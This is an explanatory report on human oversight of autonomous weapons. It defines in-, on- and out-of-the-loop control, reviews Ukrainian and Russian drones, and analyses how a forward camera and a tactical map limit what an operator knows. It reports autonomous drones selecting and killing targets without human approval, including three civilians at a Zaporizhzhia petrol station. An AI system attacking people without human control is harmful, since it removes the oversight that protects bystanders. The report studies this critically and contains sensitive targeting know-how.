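# Human-in-the-loop control of autonomous weapons when operators watch a forward camera

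## What does it mean to have a human in the loop of a weapon?

A weapon has a human in the loop when it attacks only after a person, the operator, approves the attack. The operator can also stop or redirect an attack. People use the phrase for armed drones, guided missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then dive on a target), in which software helps find, track or home in on targets. In fast attacks the operator often works from the forward camera, which is mounted on the weapon or vehicle and shows what lies ahead. The positions of friendly troops, civilians and other objects usually appear on a separate map-like display, called the tactical picture, which is built from many sensors and reports.

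Suppose an operator is flying a small armed drone along a road. A vehicle appears in the forward camera, and the software draws a box round it and labels it a target. A friendly patrol is lying in a ditch forty metres to the left of the vehicle, just outside the frame. The map display shows the patrol as a blue symbol close to the vehicle's red one, because one of the soldiers carries a radio that reports their position. The software prompts the operator to approve the attack, and the operator, who is watching the video, has a few seconds to decide. If the operator approves, the attack has a human in the loop, whether or not the operator looked at the map.

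### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one attack on one target, from detection through identification, decision, release and guidance to impact or abort. Armed forces divide this sequence slightly differently. For targets that appear unplanned, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding is detecting the target, which here happens when the vehicle enters the video. Fixing means confirming what the object is and where it is, well enough to permit an attack. Tracking means following it continuously; a crew that loses the track may have to fix the target again. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon and a desired effect, check the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to bystanders, and obtain approval. In the "engage" step, the operator receives the order and attacks,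 and in the "assess" step, someone evaluates the result.

This doctrine is written mainly for a headquarters with many specialists, so it applies only loosely to a lone drone operator. The U.S. Air Force recognizes that when the aircraft that detects a target can also strike it, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, and the later steps may be completed without a lengthy approval process. In the patrol case, the operator would then have to determine who else is near the vehicle while handling everything else, all within a few seconds.

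Engagement authority is the right, granted by a commander, to decide that forces may attack a particular target. A commander can delegate it to an operator or let a machine exercise it within limits set by a person. For strikes planned in advance, the U.S. Air Force normally leaves it with the weapon's operator. For unplanned strikes, it should go to whichever command post has the best information or situational awareness, and commanders may pass it on to aircrews along with criteria for releasing a weapon. That rule seems to favor the drone operator, whose station has both the video and the map, but it doesn't account for whether the operator has taken in the information.

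### Approval, veto and no intervention

The usual arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. With a human in the loop, the drone does not attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it in time. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets after activation without further human involvement.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Who has to notice the patrol, and when |
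|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No attack | The operator, before approving |
| On the loop | The drone attacks | The operator, before the last moment at which a stop order works |
| Out of the loop | The drone attacks | Whoever activated the drone, before activation |

The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses different terms, based on who selects the target. The White House has since ordered the department to update it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions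 Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

The match is rough because the directive lets an operator select a group of targets. The operator may release a weapon against a particular formation of enemy tanks without approving the attack on any one tank, and the directive still classes that weapon as semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The definition leaves unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. If "in the loop" means a person approving each attack, this weapon does not have a human in the loop even when the formation stays together.

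Other writers define these terms differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses a self-aiming rifle as an example of a system with a human *on* the loop. The rifle decides when to shoot but will not work until a human has selected the target, so by the definition used here it has a human *in* the loop. A reader who sees either phrase in a contract or a press release therefore needs to check what the writer means by it.

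One weapon can also fall into different classes at different points in its flight. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates its own intercept course. The pilot is in the loop when choosing the target but not during the interception.

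The small drone in the patrol case can mix these roles even further. Suppose that after the operator approves the target, the drone switches to terminal guidance, meaning it steers itself onto the target in the last part of the flight, and that an abort button still works during the dive. The operator was in the loop for the decision and is on the loop for the approach, but is out of the loop in the last instant, when a stop order would arrive too late. If the operator notices the patrol's symbol during the dive, they can stop the attack only if the drone has not yet reached that last stage.

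Whether a weapon has a human in the loop depends on more than its engineering. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission autonomously, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop.

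### What the operator has to know

A sound decision to attack depends on at least four facts: what the target is, who is near it, whether orders permit the attack, and whether the operator can still stop it. The operator learns these facts in different ways.

U.S. Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels of identity: whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends. A clear video image may show that a vehicle is a lorry of a certain make, but it can be much harder to tell from the image whose lorry it is, particularly where both sides drive the same models. The doctrine therefore lists electronic means of identification alongside visual recognition.

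The tactical picture is meant to show the people nearby. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines the American version, the common tactical picture, as "an accurate and complete display of relevant tactical data" that draws on data links and on ground, intelligence and sensor networks. That definition specifies what the display should be, but a real map shows only what people or equipment have reported. The patrol would disappear from it if the radio failed, and a family in a farmhouse may never have been on it. Even so, the map is the only place in this example where the patrol appears.

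Permission comes from the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when forces may fight and within what limits, and from any restrictions on the target or area. An operator may remember these or hear them over the radio. They can change while the drone is in the air, and the operator can't see that change through a camera.

Whether the attack can still be stopped depends on the decision window, the time from when the operator first has usable information to the last moment a decision can take effect. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. That rule would apply to a drone that strays or loiters too long, but it would not help the patrol in the example, because that drone is operating at the time and place the operator intended.

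An operator can have these facts on a screen without knowing them. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The standard account, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. For the patrol, level one is seeing the blue symbol. Level two is understanding that forty metres is close enough for the warhead to hurt the soldiers. Level three is predicting where they will be when the drone arrives, which matters if they have started walking towards the vehicle. An operator can fail at any of these levels and still press the button. Awareness can also differ from one object to another. An operator may know exactly what the vehicle is, what it is doing and where it will be in five seconds, and have no idea that the patrol exists.

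### The quarrel over the metaphor

"The loop" came into this debate from control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The loop there was almost literal. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, an actuator corrects the difference, and the sensor measures again. A person could be part of that circuit. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) adds that, for engineers, the human in the loop was someone who could halt the system.

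DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop the phrase "human in the loop", partly because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. Writers on weapons differ just as widely. DiNapoli cites James Baker, who holds that a human is always in the loop in some manner because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. DiNapoli also cites the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who holds that a human who only gives the initial order is out of the loop.

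A more damaging complaint here is that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the human's part. Someone who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on is in the loop. DiNapoli applies this to C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human certifies each target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to act. DiNapoli also objects that focusing on the loop draws attention away from people involved earlier, who in the patrol case would include whoever decided to put the map on a separate display. Both DiNapoli and Providence dislike taking the machine's task as given and then looking for a place to put the person. They would start from the human task and ask where a machine could help.

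Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing*, arguing that the phrase often serves to make a system sound safe. They are writing about AI decision systems in general, in fields such as health care and finance, and only part of their case carries over to weapons. They hold that such systems contain no real loop, because nothing flows back to where the information came from. A remotely operated drone does have a loop, because video comes down the link and commands go back up. Their distinction between an information loop and a control loop does apply to weapons. A person in an information loop is kept informed but isn't expected to act, as when a friend promises to keep you in the loop. In a control loop, the person's action changes what the machine does. The drone operator is certainly in the control loop but, as far as the patrol is concerned, may not be in the information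 loop at all.

Critics have a point that the phrase "human in the loop" is vague, but it still identifies who must act before a weapon uses force. If a drone has a human in the loop, it cannot attack until an identifiable person acts, so a dead radio link or a distracted operator prevents the attack. With a human on the loop, the same failures let the attack proceed. The Altius shows that this large practical difference can exist between two ways of running the same machine. DiNapoli concedes that loops may be useful for describing single, isolated and well-defined decision cycles. One request to approve one drone's attack on one vehicle is about as close to that as a weapon gets, though a swarm or a headquarters full of software would not fit as well.

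The phrase "human in the loop" describes a person's control over a weapon without specifying what that person can see. American policy does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite such a rule. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Wilson and colleagues propose asking of any such system who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention makes a difference. The answers would differ between two versions of a drone that both have a human in the loop, if one marks a patrol's position at the edge of the video and the other shows only the video.

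## How is the authority to attack shared between people and machines today?

Most self-guiding drones in combat today attack a target that a person has picked out on video, and the machine takes over only for the last part of the flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war in Ukraine.

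Pilots of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, confirm a target on camera and then let the interceptor complete the approach. One interceptor, the British-Ukrainian Octopus, reportedly does not need human approval for each attack. In the United States, companies and the Air Force are experimenting with uncrewed combat aircraft that take orders from a person in a crewed aircraft. Makers and reporters describe how these attacks start more fully than how they end, so gaps in the table are marked "not described".

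| | Attack drone with terminal guidance | P1-SUN and LITAVR interceptors | Octopus interceptor | Uncrewed combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | The operator | The pilot, often after software has highlighted it | Reportedly the machine, under rules set beforehand | A battle manager in another aircraft |
| What does that person see? | Video from the drone | Video from the drone; a P1-SUN navigator also has a map | Not described | A touchscreen |
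| What does the machine do next? | Steers itself onto the target | Steers itself towards the target | Finds and destroys the incoming drone | Flies and fights by itself |
| Until when can a person stop it? | As long as an override can reach it | P1-SUN: until the strike order. LITAVR: during the approach, last moment not described | Not described | New commands are possible; last moment not described |
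| What happens if the link fails? | Some drones carry on to the target | Not described | Not described | Not described |

### Attack drones with terminal guidance

The drone in the patrol example is what soldiers call an FPV drone, for "first-person view", because the pilot flies by the forward camera, usually through goggles. The pilot marks a target on the video before terminal guidance takes over. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that by around the end of 2024 drones could recognize a target from about one kilometre away in combat, and from two in good conditions. It puts the success rate at 70 to 80 percent with automatic navigation, against 10 to 20 percent without. These figures are rough, since the study draws on interviews with people who use or sell the drones. Automatic navigation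 improves the success rate because the drone can keep steering itself if jamming breaks the radio link.

CSIS found that Ukrainian operators could override the automatic functions, which puts them on the loop during the approach. But the override signal has to reach the drone, and jamming, which can block it, is one of the main reasons for fitting terminal guidance. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and can lock on will keep heading for their target if the connection breaks. Losing the link before lock-on therefore prevents the attack, but losing it afterwards leaves the operator unable to stop it. An operator who locked on to the vehicle, lost the link and only then noticed the patrol on the map could not call off the attack.

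The operator's choice of target can also be less exact than it looks. The trade site DroneXL, retelling a New York Times dispatch in June 2026, described a test by the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. A pilot marked points near a green minivan as it drove in and out of some trees, and the software shifted the aim onto the van. If two vehicles had been side by side, the software would have had to determine which one the pilot meant. CSIS similarly reports that Ukrainian forces expect a self-navigating drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target, a tolerance that matters more when friendly soldiers are nearby.

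In the same tests, members of SkyFall's team played Russian soldiers walking across a clearing. The drone's software found one of them and waited for the pilot to order a strike or stand down. DroneXL notes that software still can't tell friendly from enemy soldiers by camera. The pilot therefore has to make that identification from the same video.

### Interceptors that complete the approach

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Iranian-designed Shahed drones, and Ukraine sends cheap interceptor drones against them. One of these, SkyFall's P1-SUN, costs about $1,000. In a demonstration against a replica Shahed, its software found the target long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen. The pilot flew towards the target until its shape was clear, ordered the interceptor to follow it and let go of the controls. The interceptor then steered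 itself, and the pilot pressed a final button for the strike. SkyFall counts dozens of these assisted strikes since November 2025 among thousands of interceptions overall, which suggests that pilots still fly most interceptions by hand.

The LITAVR, from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, leaves the pilot less to do at the end of an attack. According to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, the system highlights a target up to two kilometres away, the pilot confirms it by eye and presses "Intercept", and the drone flies to the target. The pilot can still control the thrust and set off the warhead. The LITAVR can also explode on contact, so it will probably attack even if the pilot does nothing more after pressing "Intercept". The P1-SUN in the demonstration needed a second order, which kept its pilot in the loop until the strike, whereas a LITAVR pilot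 is on the loop once the interceptor has taken over.

Automation is spreading to the other steps. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in 2026 that one company had automated 95 percent of an interception. DroneXL identifies the company as MaXon, whose interceptor takes over after an operator selects a target and authorizes the attack. The operator presses two buttons. SkyFall is testing a system that would launch interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack, which could let one pilot oversee several engagements. DroneXL notes that nobody has said publicly what would happen to the remaining human steps if hundreds of Shaheds arrived at once.

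Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers who took the P1-SUN course in Ukraine, describe a crew of two in *Interceptor Training and Employment*. The pilot flies by video. The navigator uses a tablet map similar to the ATAK application that American troops use, manages the route and timing, guides the pilot to the target by voice and, later in the course, keeps the antenna pointed at the aircraft. Bower and Martire think the navigator should be the more experienced of the two, and they criticize American training for concentrating on the pilot.

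In this crew, the navigator watches the map, which is one way to catch the patrol that shows up only there. The pilot still depends on the navigator to notice things and report them in time, and the navigator also has to look after an antenna. Having a second person also doesn't guarantee that the map is right. Bower and Martire call identifying friendly forces a difficult challenge, especially where several teams defend overlapping areas.

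They are also sceptical of automation. In April 2026 they wrote that finding and destroying a threat at the push of a button was "economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needed costly radars, cameras and computers and unreliable AI models. Two months later DroneXL reported that MaXon's interceptors, which cost roughly $3,500 each, had made their first confirmed combat interceptions on June 8. The objection about cost now looks weaker, at least for automating the flight to the target. MaXon still relies on an operator to choose that target, and the interceptions don't show how crews would recognize friendly aircraft.

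Bower and Martire want American units to standardize what a crew does when the link drops, as crewed aviation does for emergencies. On the course, students flew drones back parallel to their takeoff path and clear of friendly soldiers, in case the link or a motor failed while the drone was carrying a primed explosive. That procedure covers the return flight. DroneXL and Censor.NET describe the automated approach but not what happens if the link drops during it. The steering runs on board, so a LITAVR might well continue to its target, but its pilot would lose control of the throttle and the ability to detonate remotely.

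Evidence from interceptors applies only partly to attacks on ground targets. The work is divided in much the same way, with a pilot confirming the target on video and then handing the steering to the machine. But identification is easier for interceptor pilots, because a Shahed has a known shape, carries nobody and usually appears against the sky. They could still bring down a friendly drone or aircraft by mistake, but they don't have to decide whether a man beside a lorry is a soldier.

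### The Octopus and approval for each intercept

Britain and Ukraine jointly developed Octopus, a drone with a sensor in its nose, to destroy Shahed drones. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, says that its design lets it detect and destroy incoming drones without a human approving each intercept. The article treats Octopus as an example of supervised autonomy, in which commanders set the rules in advance and the machine fires within fractions of a second.

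Other accounts neither confirm nor contradict The Cipher Brief's unsourced claim that nobody has to approve an Octopus intercept. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, written in 2025 by the land-warfare researcher Jack Watling, says that the drone uses image recognition to guide itself in the terminal phase. That description would also fit a LITAVR, which needs a pilot to press a button. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *British Government representatives were briefed on the latest version* refers to an AI-based control system, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Deploy 8,000 Octopus Interceptor Drones Against Russian Attacks* refers to automatic guidance, but neither specifies who approves an intercept. An official answer would be useful, since 8,000 of these drones are due to reach Ukrainian forces.

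The Cipher Brief also argues that such a weapon ought to work this way. It says that in a mass attack, waiting for a person to approve every intercept could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting the machine fire under agreed rules. It would keep individual approval for slower decisions with higher stakes. The argument is strongest for targets like the Shahed, which is a flying bomb, but it assumes that the defenders know what else is in the air. Watling describes how Ukraine built a common air picture for its defence units from cheap acoustic sensors, mobile spotting teams and a digital map. If no one checks each target, a friendly aircraft missing from that picture has one less protection against being shot down.

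### Uncrewed aircraft directed from a cockpit

In late 2024 Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division and the University of Iowa tested a system in which a person chose the targets and software flew the attacking aircraft. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets* reports that a "battle manager" in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29 jets, which the software flew by sending commands directly to their autopilots. The two L-29s worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets, using simulated sensors and weapons. It was the third test in the series and the first in which a person supervised the software in real time.

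The battle manager picked the enemy aircraft and left the manoeuvring to the machines. The machines had much more to do than in terminal guidance, because the L-29s had to coordinate with each other while fighting an opponent that could respond. The battle manager could issue new commands during the fight. The War Zone's account does not cover how late a command could arrive and still work, or what the jets would have done if they had lost contact. Nobody fired a real weapon, so the test is evidence that a person can assign targets this way, but it provides little evidence about whether that person would catch a mistake.

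Michael Atwood, an executive at the drone manufacturer General Atomics, tried directing drones by tablet from a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" at the same time, let alone operate its weapons. John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, said a touchscreen was perhaps the fastest way to begin experimenting but might not be the final design. The tablet nonetheless remains in the US Air Force's programme for planned uncrewed fighters, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Trimble's *Bashi Tablet Unveiled As Interface Between F-22s, CCAs* reports on a tablet called Bashi for directing these aircraft, as the first prototypes begin weapons tests.

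The FPV pilot watches one target closely and may miss what surrounds it. Someone who assigns targets on a tablet may have a wider view, but depends on the display to identify each aircraft correctly and may be flying a fighter at the same time.

### Training, qualification and authority

The article on The Cove distinguishes between training, qualification and authority for FPV drones. Training teaches the skills, and qualification formally certifies that they meet a standard. Neither gives a soldier engagement authority, which has to come from a commander.

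The P1-SUN course certifies that someone can operate this interceptor, but a commander still has to decide what that person may attack. Bower and Martire joined a class of 30 to 40 people who had just finished a three-week course on another drone. Everyone had two attempts at an obstacle course without a warm-up, and nearly half failed. The rest spent several days flying a route of about ten kilometres, taking turns as pilot and navigator. They then needed 40 out of 50 in a written exam before a flight test with an instructor who had not taught them. The examiners assessed skills including assembly, navigation, arming and safe return. Those who passed received a numbered certificate approved by the head of Ukraine's military aviation authority.

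Automation shortens operators' training but does not settle who should have the authority to attack. CSIS reports that soldiers could learn to use a drone with automatic features in half an hour to a day, which makes sense if the machine does the difficult flying. But judging whether a vehicle is hostile, or whether a patrol is too close, is no easier than before, and the people making that judgment may now have had far less preparation.

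Artillery has traditionally kept these roles apart. A trained observer identifies the target, checks it against the rules of engagement and calls for fire, and the gun crew fires without choosing the target. An FPV pilot can do all of it alone in seconds. The Cove describes three ways of assigning the authority:

- **An observer decides.** The pilot joins a fire support team, and a qualified observer identifies and authorizes each target. This is the article's preferred default. It is slower and needs reliable communication between the two.
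- **A commander approves a target before launch.** The pilot receives a location and a description and may attack only that target. Anything else needs new approval.
- **The pilot decides alone.** The article rejects this, and warns that it is what happens by default when an army hands out drones without making rules.

In some Ukrainian units, the crew of a reconnaissance drone reports a target to a duty officer, who orders a separate FPV pilot to attack it. According to The Cove, this arrangement tends to break down when the pace rises or an unexpected target appears. The officer may not see the pilot's video, so adding a second person helps only if that person knows something the pilot doesn't, such as the positions of friendly troops.

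To support its argument, The Cove cites United Nations monitors who found in 2025 that FPV pilots had struck civilians on bicycles, on buses and in ambulances despite being able to see them. It also describes Russian pilots who attacked civilian or doubtful targets when their batteries were running low and they had not found their assigned target. The low-battery cases directly support the argument, since a pilot who needs fresh approval has a reason to stop. The wider finding is weaker support, because the monitors thought some of the attacks might have been deliberate, and a second officer would not have prevented a killing that the unit wanted.

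### Authority over a target, a class or an area

A commander can limit what a machine may attack in several ways, and each requires a person to know something different beforehand.

The narrowest authority covers a single target. The operator marks one vehicle, and the drone may attack only that vehicle. To decide well, the operator needs to know what the vehicle is and who is near it now. Most FPV drones with terminal guidance work like this, and so does the LITAVR.

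Delegation by class allows a machine to attack anything of a certain kind, such as Shahed drones or fuel tanks. Whoever sets the class has to consider everything within the machine's reach that belongs to it or that the software might mistake for it. In the patrol example, permission to attack "military vehicles" could include the vehicle coming to collect the patrol.

In the third form, the commander sets an area and a period, and the machine may attack what it finds there during that time. The commander has to know who is in the area and who could enter it before the period ends. The patrol would be safe only if it stayed outside the boundary throughout. A map helps more than a camera here, because most of the area is out of view when the commander decides.

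Real missions combine these limits. An interceptor might have permission to attack only Shaheds, only over one district and only during an alert. Tight limits on target class and area can partly make up for the lack of individual approval, most easily where there are few people or friendly machines. But these limits depend on what the commander knew at launch, so they become less reliable as people move. In two reported cases, one from each side of the war in Ukraine, drones attacked under such permissions without anyone choosing the individual target.

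### The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

The first case became public on June 10, 2026, when New Scientist reported a test that Ukrainian forces had apparently carried out about two years earlier near the eastern cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, he described ten quadcopters that flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for targets by itself. The drones selected what to hit within an area that a person had chosen.

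Nobody watched the attack, and nobody could have stopped the drones once they began to search. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. Soldiers later sent human-piloted drones to look at the area and concluded from the footage that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

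The public evidence is Kokhanovskyy's own account. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to him and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, also presents it as a manufacturer's claim. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know and was describing something many people would condemn, but he also makes such drones and, according to a separate Small Wars Journal article, wants Ukraine to change its rules on them. The deaths were inferred from a later flight over a battlefield where many other weapons were in use. The test is plausible, but the number of people it killed, if any, remains unproved. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats at least two deaths as settled, which goes beyond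 this evidence.

Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions have kept the project from advancing since. Sources in the defence industry told New Scientist that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack on people. His next project, a battery of 64 interceptors, keeps a person at the last step. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths have been reported so far. These tests would be compatible with the prohibition if the targets were equipment and not people, but this is unclear from the available reports.

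### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has better evidence. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on August 24 that one of the drones had been operating autonomously. Its account relies on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and investigators who examined wreckage.

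The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes how the attack is thought to have worked. In this account, the operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and software trained to recognize propane tanks selected the final target near the end of the flight. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded before reaching the tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which is delegation by class. They also selected the place, which limited the class to the tanks at one petrol station in a city.

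Several findings support the claim that no one was controlling the drone. The drones recovered from these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that flew to the station sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. They said the one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object it was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

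Meduza notes that the reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The contents of that wreckage are known only from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. The deaths and the existence of this type of drone are well established. Ukraine's finding that this particular drone chose its own target is well supported, but no outside body has confirmed it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) gives a similar assessment from experts. The later reports all depend on the same newspaper investigation, so they do not strengthen the evidence.

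On this account, the three people died because the drone hit or came too close to a building on its way to something else, not because the software mistook them for tanks. A pilot watching the forward camera might have seen the building and steered away, or seen people sheltering and broken off the attack, though a pilot determined to hit the tanks might have killed more people. Without a link, nobody could control the drone in flight, and those who programmed it before takeoff were the last people who could have considered who might be at the petrol station.

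## What does a forward camera show, and what does it leave out?

A pilot steering the Zaporizhzhia drone by its forward camera could have avoided the building only if it was in the frame and large enough to make out. Designers usually have to trade field of view against detail, because a wider lens shows more of the surroundings but makes everything in the picture smaller.

### Width against detail

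The field of view is the angle between the left and right edges of the picture. If a camera with field of view θ points at a target R metres away, the strip it shows at that distance has a width of

W = 2R tan(θ/2)

At a distance of R metres, a camera with a horizontal angle of view θ covers a strip W = 2R tan(θ/2) metres wide. If the image is N pixels wide, each metre of the strip gets N/W pixels, so a target s metres across spans about Ns/W pixels.

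In the patrol example, suppose the vehicle is 3 metres across and 1,000 metres away, in the centre of an image 1,280 pixels wide. The patrol is 40 metres to its left.

| Field of view | Width shown at 1,000 m | Width of the vehicle in the image | Distance at which the patrol leaves the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | about 3,460 m | 1 pixel | 23 m |
| 30° | about 536 m | 7 pixels | 149 m |
| 5° | about 87 m | 44 pixels | 916 m |

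The 120° lens shows the operator more than three kilometres of countryside, in which the vehicle is a single dot. With the 5° lens, the operator may be able to tell what kind of vehicle it is, but can't see anything more than 44 metres to either side. The patrol is still in view, less than 4 metres from the edge.

As the drone flies towards the vehicle, W shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, and the patrol leaves the frame once half of W is less than 40 metres. With the 30° lens, this happens about 149 metres from the vehicle. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in about five seconds, so the operator can't see the patrol for the last five seconds of the approach, when the vehicle is easiest to identify.

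Changing the lens changes when this happens, but not how well the operator can see the soldiers beforehand. Any lens loses the patrol when the frame is 80 metres wide, and at that width each metre gets 16 pixels. A soldier half a metre across the shoulders is then 8 pixels wide, which is the best view the operator will get while the vehicle stays in the centre. These soldiers are also lying in a ditch. An image 3,840 pixels wide would triple the figure to 24, if the radio link could carry it. (The formula holds for lenses that keep straight lines straight. Very wide lenses often bend them, so the 120° figures are approximate.)

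Larger drones have zoom lenses, which let an operator see a wide area or fine detail, but not both at once. Lefebvre, Wright and colleagues (2008), in *Get-in-the-Zone (GITZ) Transition Display Format*, ran a US Air Force simulation in which the camera's field of view zoomed from 48° to 0.41°. The simulated drones flew two to four nautical miles from their targets. At three nautical miles, the widest setting shows almost 5 kilometres and the narrowest about 40 metres. Participants zoomed in to identify each tank, then zoomed all the way out before moving the camera to a new one. Zooming out alone could take more than five seconds.

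### What no zoom setting can supply

Some of what the operator needs to know is missing from the video at every setting:

- **Objects behind the camera.** Another drone may be following the same route, or friendly soldiers may be moving up the road behind it.
- **Friendly identity.** A lorry may carry no marking that shows whose it is.
- **No-strike areas.** The boundary around a hospital or a water plant is a line on a map, with nothing on the ground to show it.
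- **Other weapons already assigned.** A second drone may be seconds away from the same vehicle, or artillery may be about to fire on the road.
- **Events before the video began.** The vehicle may have just unloaded its soldiers and picked up wounded people, or a family may have gone into the farmhouse.

A good tactical picture can supply most of this. For earlier events, the operator may depend on whoever was watching at the time.

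### What the camera shows better than the map

The camera shows the target almost as it is now, which is a large advantage. Video usually reaches the operator with a short delay, while a symbol on the map may be minutes old. The operator may see soldiers raising their hands, a child climbing out of the vehicle, or the software's box drawn round a tractor. Nobody is likely to enter any of these on a map in time, so a rule that the map always overrides the video would be dangerous.

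This evidence tends to appear late, however, for the same geometric reason. With the 30° lens, an arm ten centimetres thick fills less than one pixel until the drone is within about 240 metres, eight seconds from impact at 30 metres per second. An operator would need several pixels to recognize a surrender. An operator who approves the attack at 1,000 metres can see a reason to stop only during the approach, and can act on it only if an abort command still works.

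### How the tactical picture goes wrong

A symbol on the map shows where something was when it last reported. Suppose the patrol in the ditch gets up and walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second. If the map is ten seconds behind, it shows the soldiers 40 metres from the vehicle when they are only 25 metres away.

The US Army met this problem with Blue Force Tracking, a network that puts the positions of friendly units on a shared map. In an article published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, an official named Plavcan said the system helps to avoid friendly fire. But Plavcan did not regard it as a true way to tell friend from foe, because it did not share data in real time. That was soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and newer networks may be faster. Feedback up to then included no friendly-fire incidents involving units with the equipment.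 This was encouraging, but without figures for comparable units that lacked it, it was unclear how much the map had helped.

Friendly forces can also be missing from the map. According to Defense One's *Blue force blues* (2008), American and allied forces did not then share a single tracking system, so one army's patrol could be absent from another's map. Bower and Martire describe difficulty identifying friendly forces where Ukrainian teams overlap, which suggests that a version of this problem persists.

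Wrong labels are harder for an operator to spot, because the symbol appears on the map as it should. In an example from the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), the crew of a radar aircraft sees a fighter take off from an enemy airfield and reasonably infers that it is hostile. The inference depends on the radar's range and on tracking the fighter without a break. If the radar loses two aircraft as they cross and then finds them again, the "hostile" label may end up on the wrong one. Unless the display shows how each object was identified, an operator cannot tell a guess from a confirmed sighting.

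Most civilians never appear on the map, which may show a village or a hospital but not the people on the road that afternoon. An empty area means only that nobody has reported anything there, but a hurried operator could easily conclude that nobody is there.

### Attempts to widen the view

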